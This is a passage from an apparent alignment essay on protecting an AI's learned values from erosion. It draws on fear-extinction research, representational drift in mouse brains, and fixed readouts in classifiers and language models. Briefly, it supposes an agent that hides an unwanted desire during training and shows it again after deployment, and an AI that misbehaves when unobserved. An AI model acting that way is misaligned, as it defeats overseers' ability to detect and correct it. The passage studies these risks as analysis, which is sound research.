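| State | All weights, but only in chosen states | The same weights change in other states; the agent misidentifies the state; useful corrections are lost |
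| Trusted event | The value between approved lessons | The lessons are faulty or too narrow; the agent learns to tell them from ordinary life |
| Detected drift | The value until the concept changes | The detector misses slow changes or reacts to harmless ones; the wrong error enters when the gate opens |

Parameter gates and state gates both rely on a label that someone assigned at a particular time. The parameter gate requires a record of which weights carry the moon's value. The state gate requires a moon detector, which presumably uses the same concept as the critic. If that concept comes to respond to street lamps instead of the moon, the state gate blocks learning under street lamps and allows it under the moon.

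A gate that allows updates only during trusted events avoids continuous learning from a faulty reward. Byrnes's labeled video sessions work this way, and the brain appears to restrict some of its learned reactions to particular occasions. Suppose one moon sighting in ten happens in a supervised session with a return of 10, and the others bring 2. A single moon weight trained on all sightings settles at 2.8, but it stays at 10 if only the sessions train it.

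Engineers who test the agent only in sessions can also miss a problem. Suppose the weight for "moon" is updated only in sessions, while other weights are updated all the time, and a supervisor is present in every session but at no other time. The critic can then fit every return exactly with a weight of 10 for "moon", −8 for "night sky" and 8 for "supervisor". With these weights, the critic's value for a moonlit night is 10 during a session and 2 otherwise.

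Detecting change reliably is harder, but existing systems offer partial models. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent kept a simple statistical description of the screen for each game. When a blank description fitted recent screens better than all the existing ones, the agent treated the game as new. Meinert and colleagues describe a version of Memory Aware Synapses that needs no task boundaries. It updates its estimates of which weights are important when the error stops falling, which it treats as a sign that learning has settled.

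Neither signal shows whether the agent's "moon" concept still represents the moon. The agent's internal representation can change while the screen looks the same. The error also stops falling once the other weights have fully compensated for a locked value. A method that protected the important weights at that point would preserve the compensation.

A more direct detector would periodically show the agent a fixed set of moon images and measure how strongly they activate the concept. It would have to compare each measurement with the original activation. If it compared each measurement only with the previous one and tolerated changes of up to 0.05, twenty successive drops of 0.04 could take the activation from 1 to 0.2 without raising an alarm. Comparing with the original avoids this but may also raise alarms when the agent has only refined its concept. The detector would also need to test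 images of other things, such as street lamps, to detect that the concept had become too broad.

Even a perfect detector determines only when to open the gate. If the open gate lets in the ordinary TD error, the value starts to erode again. The engineer would instead need a separate procedure that finds the moon's new representation, moves the 10 to it, and removes the value from the old one. Stored images could guide that procedure for the moon, but if a concept's meaning is disputed, somebody would first have to decide what counts as the same concept.

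## Fear memories and the detection of people: learned reactions the brain updates only sometimes

Brains also hold learned reactions that later experience revises only in part, or only at certain times. The best-studied example is fear in rats and mice, which can fade with training and return weeks later. More speculatively, Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a learned detector of other people that stops learning when nobody is around.

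### Fear that returns after extinction

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone that ends with a mild electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, and researchers measure its fear by how much of the tone it spends motionless. They then play the tone many times without the shock, a procedure called extinction training, and the rat freezes less and less.

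After extinction, the fear often comes back when a few weeks pass, when the rat receives some shocks without the tone, or when it hears the tone in a different place. Researchers call these effects spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and renewal, respectively. If extinction simply corrected the tone's value, as 50 unrewarded sightings corrected the moon's, the fear would be gone. *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (Poli, Viglione and colleagues, 2023) summarizes evidence that extinction in adult animals forms a second memory that inhibits the first without erasing it. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) describes a similar competition between memories in people.

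The additive formula shows how later learning can mask a fear. Suppose the tone's fear weight is 10 when extinction begins in a new box, and the rat also has a feature for "tone in this box" with a weight of zero. If both weights learn at the same rate, they share the correction equally, so the tone ends at 5 and the combination at −5. The rat is calm in this box, but its fear of the tone is 5 in any other. If the tone's weight were locked, the combination would fall to −10, and the full fear of 10 would return elsewhere. The rat's behavior in the extinction box is the same in both cases. A return of fear therefore doesn't prove that the first association survived whole. (This calculation and the later ones with weights are original.)

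Studies of neurons give more direct evidence. Ciocchi reports in a doctoral thesis from Basel that separate neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, encode fear and extinction, and that their activity quickly reverses when fear returns in another place. *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* (2026) labeled the amygdala neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a tone. After three days of extinction, some of the mice received three shocks without the tone. The next day, they froze more at the tone than mice that had been placed in a neutral environment instead, and the labeled neurons were active again.

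*Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear* (2025) tested in rats whether neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events, control the return of extinguished fear. Artificially reactivating the neurons that had been active during the fear memory was enough to bring the fear back, while reactivating those that had been active during recall of extinction inhibited a relapse.

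The first memory may not always survive intact. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) describes evidence that the two groups of neurons increasingly overlap in part of the prefrontal cortex as extinction proceeds, so some fear neurons may join the other group. The 2026 mouse study also reports that combining extinction with physical restraint erases the memory.

An extinguished fear resembles the locked moon weight after "night sky" canceled its effect. The original association is still there, but it has little influence until the situation changes. Preserving a value such as "human flourishing" in this way would protect it poorly, because that value has to guide the agent all the time. A desire that engineers want to remove could also persist this way. The agent could stop showing it in training and show it again after deployment, because training had taught the agent an exception and left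 the desire in place.

### Nets around neurons in the amygdala

In very young rodents, extinction seems to erase fear for good, but in older ones the fear can return. *The guardians of fear* (Yong, 2009) describes how, in 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues linked this change to perineuronal nets, meshes of sugar and protein molecules that form around some neurons as the brain matures. The number of nets in the amygdala rose sharply in the third week of life, about when fears become hard to erase. Gogolla's team taught mice of different ages to fear a burst of white noise, then extinguished the fear. Mice trained before day 16 stayed unafraid even after new shocks, but the fear came back in mice trained after day 23.

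Many other things change in a mouse's brain during those weeks, so the researchers also removed the nets from three-month-old adults by injecting an enzyme, chondroitinase ABC. The nets were gone a day later. The treated mice learned to fear the noise as well as other adults did, but extinction worked as it does in very young mice.

According to *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* (2024), the enzyme had no such effect when researchers injected it after fear training and before extinction. If the nets worked like a lock on a finished memory, removing them at that point should have made the memory erasable. They seem instead to affect how the brain stores the memory. Yong also reports that the enzyme severely weakened long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, so the treated mice may have stored a different or weaker kind of fear memory.

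*The extracellular matrix and perineuronal nets in memory* (2022) lists studies in which removing nets from the amygdala, the hippocampus or parts of the cortex reduced the expression of fear itself. If an animal is less afraid to begin with, a smaller return of fear is weak evidence that nets protect the memory.

Poli and colleagues addressed part of this problem by studying mice that lack Crtl1, a protein that helps the nets form. These mice have weakened nets but normal overall amounts of the main net molecules. Ten of them and ten normal littermates learned to fear a tone equally well. During the first day of extinction, the mutants came to freeze much less than the normal mice, whose freezing fell to the same level only late on the second day. A week later, the mutants still froze less, both in the extinction box and in the box where they had been shocked. The difference was still present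 after 42 days, but in the shock box it appeared only during the first two of four tones.

Faster forgetting does not explain the result. When Poli and colleagues waited nine days after fear training before starting extinction, the mutants began with about as much fear as the normal mice and then lost it faster. In separate groups of mice, pupil widening in response to a visual warning signal followed the same pattern. After extinction training, the tone activated the amygdala in normal mice but not in the mutants.

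The mutation also weakens nets outside the amygdala and was present during both fear training and extinction, so these results fit Gogolla's conclusion but can't show when the nets have their effect. The closest engineering parallel would be a rule for how the agent stores a value when first learning it, rather than a lock added later.

### Fading out the shocks

Whether extinction changes the original fear may also depend on how the animal interprets the absence of shocks. In ordinary extinction, the shocks stop abruptly. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, suspected that rats take this as a sign of a new situation and so learn about it separately. If the shocks gradually became rarer, the rats might treat extinction as part of the same situation and revise the original memory.

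All the rats first heard three tones, each ending in a shock. The next day they heard 24 tones. One group received no shocks with these tones. A second received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that the gaps grew longer. A third received shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that the gaps grew shorter. No group received shocks with the last nine tones. One experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, tested the rats again after 30 days. The other, with 8 to 12 per group, gave them two shocks without the tone a day after extinction and tested them the following day. The table gives the average share of the tone each group spent freezing.

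| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Less and less frequent | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| More and more frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The gradual group, whose shocks became increasingly rare, showed the least fear in both final tests. The third group received just as many shocks, so their order must matter. The evidence is stronger in the second experiment, where the differences were large. In the test after 30 days, the groups differed by only a few percentage points, and part of the apparent benefit came from the gradual group's higher starting level. The benefit was also slow to appear. Gershman and colleagues reported in *Corrigendum* (2021) that, with one rat removed from the analysis, both groups that had received shocks during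 extinction were more afraid the next day than at the end of the session, while the standard group was not.

Gershman and colleagues propose that a small prediction error changes the existing memory, whereas a series of large ones leads the animal to infer that it is in a new situation and form a new memory. Under the TD rule, by contrast, a larger error always produces a larger change in the same value.

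An engineer could imitate this with a gate that blocks any error larger than 3 in either direction, which would protect a value from sudden changes in reward but not from slow ones. If the moon's value is 10 and the reward suddenly falls from 10 to 2, the error is −8, so the gate blocks the update and the value stays at 10. But if the reward falls by 2 at a time and the value has time to settle after each step, every update passes and the value follows the reward down to 2.

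Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* by making the shocks weaker instead of rarer. Their rats learned to fear a tone paired with shocks of 0.8 milliamps. Over the next three days, the gradual group received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamps with the tone, followed by the tone alone. In the first experiment, these rats showed less fear two weeks later than rats that had gone straight to the tone alone. In the next three experiments, with eight rats per group, the advantage appeared sometimes after a delay and sometimes only after a reminder shock.

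Two of these experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Rats that received the same weak shocks in scrambled order gained no protection, so exposure to weak shocks alone was not enough. Switching immediately to the weakest shock did not help either, although it might have taught the rats to think of the shock as harmless.

The benefit disappeared if the rats had learned the fear in a different box, or three weeks before extinction began. In both cases, gradual extinction led to more fear in the later test than ordinary extinction did. Kennedy and colleagues had used a published mathematical model to predict that neither change would matter. They suggest that the weaker shock and the new setting together produced an error large enough for the rats to infer a new situation.

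Experiments with people have been less encouraging. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, gave each of 108 participants one of Gershman and colleagues' three schedules and measured their sweating and how much they expected a shock. The results were inconclusive because the participants who kept receiving occasional shocks did not lose their fear during extinction. Some may have noticed the pattern and waited for the next shock. Wang and colleagues also review earlier human studies, including three experiments with a total of 339 participants that found no advantage for a gradual schedule. Another study used chocolate mousse as a reward. When mousse began to follow its signal again, people who had been through gradual extinction were slower to expect it, but the training did not change how much they wanted it.

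A brief reminder may also open a memory to change. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) describes experiments in which rats or people encountered the feared signal once, 10 to 60 minutes before extinction. Their fear was then less likely to return, and in people the effect was still present a year later. The effect was limited to the signal used as the reminder, and it disappeared if extinction began six hours after the reminder. Several groups have replicated the finding, but others dispute how general it is. If the finding holds, the brain has a gate that opens for one memory at a time and lets new experience rewrite that memory for a limited period.

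### A detector that learns only when people are present

Learned fear can persist despite contrary experience, whereas Byrnes's hypothesis concerns a reaction that contrary experience has no opportunity to change. He starts by asking why people often feel compassion for someone when nothing they sense at that moment indicates a person.

He proposes that the brainstem contains inborn detectors for faces, human voices, ways of walking and certain kinds of touch. A learned predictor, one of his Thought Assessors, learns to predict from the world model's activity when these detectors will respond. Its learning rate is zero unless the detectors are responding, but it still responds to thoughts when they are not, so the thought of a distant friend can activate it and trigger the feelings that go with a real person's presence.

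Suppose the predictor responds to thoughts of a friend with an output of 1. If it learned all the time, every thought of the friend when the person was alone would count as a mistake, because there was no face or voice. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten such thoughts would reduce the output to 0.35. Under Byrnes's rule the output stays at 1, and the next meeting can correct it if the friend's representation has changed.

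This would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends whenever they can benefit from it. Byrnes compares an AI that can misbehave in a laboratory without getting caught to himself, choosing whether to hurt aliens so far away that he could never meet them. If the AI's reward depends only on what others can observe, undetected misbehavior doesn't lower its reward, and learning pushes it toward whatever brings more reward. Byrnes would feel bad as soon as he thought about the aliens' suffering, even if they had no faces and spoke in gurgles.

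All of this is a hypothesis that Byrnes derived from general principles of neuroscience and from everyday behavior, not from recordings of such a detector switching its learning on and off. The fear experiments don't test it, because they involve a different reaction and different cues.

Taken literally, the rule also fails to teach the predictor not to respond to a teapot, because the predictor learns only when a person is present, so every training example is labeled "person". Suppose it has one feature for the friend and one that is always active, with both weights starting at zero and learning at the same rate. Both weights end at 0.5, so the predictor's output is 1 for the friend but still 0.5 for a teapot. To avoid this, the brain would need some training examples without people, or inborn cues that vary in strength. Byrnes calls his description oversimplified.

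Even with a better rule, the boundary of "person" would be uncertain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says the inborn cues reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria, but that individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. Motivation and reasoning also affect what people care about. Somebody may start to care about bees after reading a blog post, or ignore another person's suffering because sympathy is unpleasant. An AI with a similar detector could be indifferent to people, or could spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears.

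### Trapped priors

The same arrangement can preserve an unwanted reaction. In 2021, the writer Scott Alexander used the term "trapped prior" for a belief so strong that it shapes how a person experiences the evidence against it. Someone terrified of spiders feels afraid when they meet a harmless garden spider, and that fear seems to confirm that spiders are frightening.

Byrnes explains this with a predictor that can cause the reaction it predicts. One Thought Assessor learns to predict bodily arousal, such as a racing heart. In what he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the brain produces the arousal because the assessor predicted it, and the arousal then confirms the prediction. The brain has no other signal to show that this particular spider did not warrant the reaction.

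To put this in numbers, let m be the share of the arousal that comes from the prediction itself, and let the rest reflect the true danger. The error is then

δ = (1 − m)(true danger − prediction)

With m = 0.9, this has the same effect as a gate that passes a tenth of each update. A fear of 10 then fades as slowly as the moon's value did behind such a gate, and is still about 6.1 after 50 harmless encounters. With m = 1, the fear never changes. Byrnes thinks such a fear could survive thousands of encounters, and changing it may require carefully designed exposure therapy, in which a patient faces the feared thing under controlled conditions.

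In a phobia of this kind, unlike an extinguished fear, the person has learned nothing new, because the error that should have driven the learning was too small or missing. The rat in the extinction box keeps its old fear but has also learned that the tone is safe there. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) connects the two, since a patient whose fear subsides in therapy may relapse if the original association becomes dominant again.

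### Paused learning and kindness

Paused updates can produce phobias such as the fear of spiders but, as Byrnes acknowledged in 2026, they do not by themselves make anyone kind. In his account of social drives, a drive he calls "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. These feelings reverse if they regard the other person as an enemy, so the thought of that person suffering becomes pleasant. The same detector, with the same pause in its learning, could therefore sustain cruelty toward absent enemies just as well as compassion toward absent friends.

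Byrnes would probably build only the friendly version into an AI, by fixing the setting that distinguishes friends from enemies. But he doesn't think sympathy alone would make a powerful AI safe. An AI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He would add a second drive, "Approval Reward", based on what others think of oneself. In people, this drive leads to pride in being honest and helpful and to respect for what others want.

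Such pride may also need occasional contact with other people. Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating this. The pessimist argues that people go wrong when they have unchecked power or no social contact, because nobody can catch them misbehaving. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's longtime leader, stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power, and that engineers might find a setting that makes an AI less dependent on such contact. The pessimist doubts they would, citing the dilemma about when to stop updating learned reactions.

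### Building such a gate into a critic

An engineered critic doesn't start a new memory when its predictions fail unless an engineer builds that in. The agent would then keep a separate set of values for each situation it recognized. After a run of unrewarded moon sightings, it would infer that it was in a new situation and leave the original value of 10 in the old set. Rewards would no longer change that value, but it would have no effect unless the agent judged that the old situation had returned. The engineer would then have to control which set of values the agent used, rather than protect the value directly.

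Byrnes's person detector suggests a more useful design because it keeps influencing behavior while its learning is paused. In his account, the detector helps produce reward, so the critic doesn't have to learn to cancel its effect. The frozen Thought Assessors in his 2022 proposal would also help produce reward, but unlike them, the detector can resume learning whenever a trusted cue appears.

That cue has to come from something simpler than the concept it helps to teach. A face detector can run on raw images and does not depend on how the world model currently represents a person. If the world model starts to represent people with new features, the agent can connect the detector to those features the next time it actually meets someone. An engineer could detect the moon in a similar way, with fixed code that looks for a bright disc in the night sky, though the code would need to reject street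 lamps. There is no comparable cue for "human flourishing" or for most other concepts that designers would like an AI to value.

A detector's learned response can also become stale during long gaps between trusted occasions. If a friend moves away and the world model gradually represents them with new features, thoughts of the friend activate the detector less and less. A visit would correct this, but by then the detector's owner might not care enough to arrange one. How often the detector needs correction therefore depends on how quickly the representations it relies on change.

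## Fixed readouts of changing representations in mice, brain implants and classifiers

A locked value is a fixed readout, because it converts the world model's activity into a number by a rule that no longer changes. Such a readout can fail when the representation beneath it changes. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they fit a decoder to a mouse's brain activity and apply it unchanged weeks later. Their experiments show how quickly the decoder can fail, even when the mouse's task stays the same and no value error distorts the representation. In MuZero, a value error could also distort the representation.

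### What a turn costs

The additive critic's formula has a geometric form. Treat the activations of all the features as the coordinates of an arrow, and the weights as the coordinates of a second arrow. The value is then the length of one arrow times the length of the other, times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the moon produces an arrow of length 1, and the engineer locks a readout of strength 10 along its direction. If the moon's arrow later turns by an angle θ and keeps its length, the value becomes

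V = 10 cos θ

The value falls slowly at first, from 10 to 9.8 after a turn of 10° and 8.7 after 30°, then faster, to 5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. In the earlier example where the moon's activity moved mostly to a new feature, the arrow turned by 76° and became a little shorter, so the scene's value fell from 10 to 2. The value also changes if only the arrow's length changes. If the moon comes to activate the same features half as strongly, it loses half its value.

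Anything whose representation moves toward the moon's old direction gains value. If the moon's representation has turned by 60° and the representation of street lamps now lies 30° from the moon's old direction, a street lamp scores 8.7 and the moon 5, so the agent prefers street lamps.

Unrelated concepts matter less, at least at first. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always lie within a few degrees of a right angle, so an unrelated concept scores close to zero. But if the agent has 10,000 such concepts, the luckiest of them will score about 1.2. Once the moon has turned by more than 83°, it scores less than that, and the agent's favorite concept is an accident. (These figures and the later ones about the moon are original calculations.)

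A more general limit, which also covers readouts that are not simple sums, comes from Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a fixed function Φ reads a representation h, then

|Φ(hₜ) − Φ(h₀)| ≤ L ‖hₜ − h₀‖

Here h₀ is the original representation, hₜ is the representation after t training steps, and L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of movement in its input. For the moon's readout, L is 10, so if the representation moves by 0.05, the value changes by at most 0.5. The bound is less useful for large movements. A turn of 60° moves the tip of the moon's arrow by 1, so the bound allows a change of 10, although the actual change is 5.

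Chu also restricts the network's weights to keep L small, which makes the output less sensitive to drift. This is harder with a hand-assigned value. A readout that gives 10 to an arrow of length 1 and 0 to no activity must have an L of at least 10, so reducing L below 10 would also reduce the value the engineer wanted to protect.

### Odor codes that drift

*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues; preprint 2020, final version in *Nature* 2021) measures how far a representation turns in practice. The researchers recorded from the mice's piriform cortex, a brain region that researchers had thought identifies smells. The mice were awake but had no task. Every eight days, from day 0 to day 32, they smelled four or eight odors, seven times each. The team followed 379 neurons in six mice over the whole period.

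Neurons gained and lost responses to particular odors, and only 2.8% responded stably throughout. The strength of a neuron's response to an odor explained 94% of the variation in other trials on the same day. That share fell to 52% after 8 days, 31% after 16, 22% after 24 and 8% after 32. A classifier that used the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff identified 74% of odors correctly on day 0. On day 32, the same classifier identified 33%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

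The cortex still distinguished the odors. A new classifier fitted to a later day's activity worked nearly as well on that day as the original classifier had on day 0. The original failed on later days mainly because it no longer matched the neural code.

Schoonover and colleagues estimated the drift at about 1.3° a day, after subtracting the angle between repeated measurements on the same day. If the moon's representation turned steadily at that rate, a locked value of 10 would be 7.5 after 32 days. But the correlation between response strengths fell from 0.97 within a day to 0.28 after 32 days, and multiplying the value by the ratio of these correlations would leave only about 3. One reason for the gap is that angles due to noise and drift do not simply add up in a high-dimensional space, so subtracting the same-day angle understates the drift.

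Making an odor important to mice did not stabilize its representation. In another experiment, five mice received foot shocks with one odor. The code for that odor then drifted by 1.2° a day, about as fast as the codes for neutral odors, yet the mice still tried to escape the odor 16 days after the first test. The learned reaction therefore outlasted the code in this region. A later region may keep updating its readout, or the reaction may depend on a different route through the brain. The olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, also sends them directly to areas involved in emotion and action.

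Frequent exposure slowed the drift. Mice's neural representations of odors they smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odors. When daily exposure stopped, the representations of familiar odors drifted as fast as the others. If artificial networks behaved similarly, concepts that the agent seldom encountered would be at greater risk of drift, and replaying recorded scenes of the moon might help keep its representation in place, even without reward.

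Recordings from the olfactory bulb give some reason to doubt that the brain could rely on a stable code there. In *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyzed recordings from mice that smelled the same odors over seven to nine days. The responses weakened, and the directions that represented the odors rotated. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* compares responses four weeks apart and describes them as relatively stable because a fixed classifier stayed well above chance, although the classifier lost more than a third of its accuracy.

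| Fixed classifier | Time between training and test | Accuracy on the same day | Accuracy later | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piriform cortex, early response (Schoonover and colleagues) | 32 days | 74% | 33% | 25% |
| Olfactory bulb, two similar odors (Zheng and colleagues) | 6 days | 71% | 56% | 50% |
| Olfactory bulb, awake mice (*Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*) | 4 weeks | 52% | 33% | Well below 33% |

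Codes can keep their arrangement even when they move. Zheng and colleagues examined eight mixtures of two odors, from mostly one to mostly the other, and found that the codes for these mixtures moved from day to day but largely kept their order along a line. But Schoonover and colleagues studied very different odors in the piriform cortex and found that the arrangement of the codes changed too.

If all of an agent's concepts rotated together, an engineer could keep a locked value on the moon by measuring the rotation on a few concepts that are easy to test, such as "sun" and "star", and rotating the moon's readout by the same amount. If each concept moved independently, the engineer would have to find the moon's representation again.

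### How much updating keeps a readout accurate

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) studied mice that had already learned to run through a virtual maze. They fitted decoders to recordings from the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movements. The decoders estimated the mouse's position, speed and direction of view as weighted sums of neural activity. The main comparisons covered four mice, with 101 to 146 neurons each, over 7 to 15 days.

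A decoder fitted on one day made larger errors on other days, and the errors grew as the days got further apart. But a single decoder fitted to all the days did only slightly worse than a separate decoder for each day. On any one day, many sets of weights work almost equally well, so one set can work acceptably on every day. A shared decoder failed sooner under simulated random drift of the same speed, which suggests that the real drift changes the directions that carry useful information less than random drift would.

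An engineer who locks a value cannot fully use this. Rule and colleagues found the shared decoder from all the days' data, including the last day's, but the engineer must choose the weights before the later representations exist. In the piriform cortex, training a classifier on several earlier days did not improve its accuracy on later ones. Choosing the most dependable neurons may not work either. In the maze recordings, no more than 1% of neurons consistently ranked among the most informative tenth.

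Small weight updates were enough to keep the decoders accurate as the representations changed. When Rule and colleagues let the weights change by roughly 12% to 25% between sessions, the decoders were as accurate as separate daily ones. A simple learning rule that corrected the weights after each error needed changes of about 10% a day to do about as well as the shared decoder. With 1,238 neurons pooled from several mice, the necessary change fell below 4% a day, compared with the 93% that random drift would have required.

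That learning rule compared each estimate with the mouse's true position. The moon has no measurable true value to compare with, because the intended value of 10 exists only in the engineer's plan. Suppose drift has lowered the value from 10 to 9, and a sighting brings a return of 2. Labeling the sighting "10" gives an error of 10 − 9 = +1, which moves the weights toward the moon's new representation. Learning from reward gives an error of 2 − 9 = −7, which pushes the value further down. Changing the learning rate would not fix this, because the two errors have opposite signs. The readout can follow the concept only if its corrections come from a source other than reward.

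### Changes in the code and changes in the recording

A decoder can also fail because the measurements have changed. If a probe slips and starts to record a neighboring neuron, the brain's code will seem to have changed even if it has not.

Schoonover and colleagues took several precautions against this mistake. They cemented the probe to the skull and identified each neuron by the shape of its electrical pulses. Over 32 days, a neuron's pulse shape had a typical correlation of 0.97 with its original shape, compared with 0.31 between different neurons. The neurons' estimated positions typically moved by 3.5 micrometers, less than half the distance to the most similar neuron nearby. The comparison of familiar and unfamiliar odors is an even better check. A slipping probe would have disturbed the codes for both, because they were recorded from the same neurons in the same sessions, but the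 codes for familiar odors drifted less than half as fast as those for unfamiliar ones.

Brain implants that let a paralyzed person move a cursor use a decoder to translate electrical signals, often from the motor cortex, into movement. Over time, the electrodes may shift, scar tissue may weaken the signals, or a recorded neuron may die. The user's own brain activity may also change with practice. To recalibrate the decoder, the user attempts a series of known movements, which provides new pairs of signals and intended movements.

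Recalibrating a decoder can help whether the neural code or the electrodes changed, so an improvement afterward doesn't show which one caused the problem. Rule and colleagues note that primary motor areas can have remarkably stable codes. Where they do, an implant's decoder may decline mostly because of the electrodes, and its decline would be a poor guide to how quickly an AI's concepts change.

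An engineer can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, without electrodes, so if the same image of the moon now produces a different value through a locked readout, the network itself must have changed. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rigid rotation of the whole code can look like a distortion when only some of the neurons are recorded. With access to every activation, the engineer can tell the two apart and use the rotation to correct the readout.

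### Value codes that appear stable

Some codes for value seem to change less than codes for smells. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) taught mice that some odors were always followed by a drink, some half the time and some never. In recordings from several brain regions, about 14% of the neurons that responded to the odors did so in proportion to the chance of a drink. Many others followed a similar pattern.

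In separate mice, the researchers tracked 371 neurons in part of the prefrontal cortex over three training sessions on different days. Each neuron's activity resembled its own activity in the previous session much more than it resembled the activity of other neurons. A model fitted to the third session predicted activity in the first two sessions better than chance. In mice that learned a second set of odors, neurons represented value similarly for both sets.

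The representation of value can be stable even in a region where odor codes drift. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* (Daste, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of neurons in the piriform cortex while mice learned which odors led to water. One group sends signals to the prefrontal cortex, and the other sends them back to the olfactory bulb. The researchers trained a classifier to separate one rewarded odor from one unrewarded odor, then tested it on a different pair so that it could not succeed just by recognizing the odors.

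Classifiers trained in one session and tested in another kept more of their accuracy when they used neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex than when they used the other group. The two groups did not differ in this way when the classifiers had to identify the odors. The evidence is limited because the researchers could track only 41 neurons in one group and 46 in the other over three sessions. The neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex also distinguished rewarded odors mainly toward the end of each trial, when the mice were responding, so part of the stable signal may reflect licking.

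At least one related code can stay stable for weeks. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* describes recordings from eight mice on 13 days over a 24-day period. About 48% of the prefrontal neurons were active on every recording day, and individual neurons kept similar preferences for left or right turns. This code represents a feature of the task rather than its value.

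These results suggest that it matters where a value is attached. An engineer might find a part of the world model where the representation of "moon" changes less than in the layers that process images. But a stable value code in a mouse does not show that a locked value would keep working. In Ottenheimer and colleagues' experiment, each odor predicted the same chance of a drink in every session, so the mice had no reason to revise its value. A more relevant experiment would change the reward after the animal had learned the value, block the resulting updates, and test whether the old value stayed attached to the odor as its neural code changed.

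### Following a code without labels

A readout may be able to follow a drifting code without rewards or labels. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulated a population of neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular direction. On the first day, their decoder learned these preferences from labeled examples. After that, it received only the neurons' activity.

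Neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together, so when a neuron's preference changed, it began to fire with a different set of neurons. The decoder used this change to estimate the new preference, and it stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance. But each day's estimates started from the previous day's, so mistakes accumulated and could eventually ruin the readout, though this took longer in larger populations.

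The decoder also did better in simulations where a few neurons changed abruptly and the rest stayed the same than in simulations where every neuron changed a little each day. This was true even when both kinds of drift would have ruined a fixed decoder equally fast, because small changes are easy to confuse with noise. Micou and O'Leary then found a mixture of the two kinds in two sets of mouse recordings. Their fit attributed about 74% of the changes in the parietal cortex and 58% in the visual cortex to sudden jumps, though they consider the comparison preliminary.

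Suppose the moon's locked value of 10 is spread over five features worth 2 each. One of them stops responding to the moon, so the value falls to 8, and a new feature begins to respond instead. The new feature is active whenever the other four are, so the readout could assign it the missing 2. This update does not use reward, so reward cannot erode the value.

Such a rule could also spread value to the wrong features. "Night sky" is usually active along with "moon", so a rule that gives value to any feature active with "moon" would also give some to "night sky". The rule would have to exclude "night sky" because it was already active before the old feature stopped responding, and so is not a replacement.

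The surroundings can change too, and Micou and O'Leary stress that a decoder with access only to neural activity may be unable to distinguish this from a change in the code. If a city installs lamps along a path where the agent often sees the moon, "lamp" and "moon" will start to be active together even though neither representation has changed. Micou and O'Leary present the simulated decoder as a best case, not as a description of what the brain does. It was given the general form of the neurons' responses, the amount of noise and how preferences tend to drift. An engineer would not have such exact knowledge of how a world model represents the moon, let alone "human flourishing".

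### Classifiers and language models

Artificial classifiers can also appear to forget a class when only their stored readout is out of date. Some image classifiers store an average feature vector, called a prototype, for each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. If the network later learns other classes, its features change without the stored prototypes being updated.

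Suppose the prototypes for "moon" and "street lamp" are at right angles, and further training rotates the features of both by 50° in the direction from the moon prototype to the lamp prototype. Images of the moon now lie 50° from the old moon prototype but only 40° from the old lamp prototype, so the classifier labels every moon a street lamp. The network can still separate the two perfectly, and new prototypes would restore its accuracy. One can distinguish a lost concept from a misplaced readout by fitting a new readout to the current features and checking whether it works, as the neuroscientists did when they fitted new decoders on later days.

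The example also shows that accuracy does not always track value. As the turn increases from 44° to 46°, the classifier goes from labeling every moon correctly to labeling them all wrongly, while a locked value only falls from 7.2 to 6.9. Conversely, if no other prototype is nearby, a classifier may remain perfectly accurate after the moon has lost half its value.

Semantic drift compensation updates old prototypes without storing old images. It measures how far current training examples have moved in the feature space and shifts each old prototype according to the movement of nearby examples. This is useful if neighboring concepts move together, as the odor mixtures did in the olfactory bulb, but would work less well if they moved independently, as the very different odors did in the piriform cortex.

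Chu's experiment measured how a fixed readout behaves while a language model changes. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that score well on a reward model trained on people's preferences. Chu added a small network that adjusts this reward, and froze that network before training the language model. The network takes as input a language model's internal representations of the question and answer, rather than the text itself.

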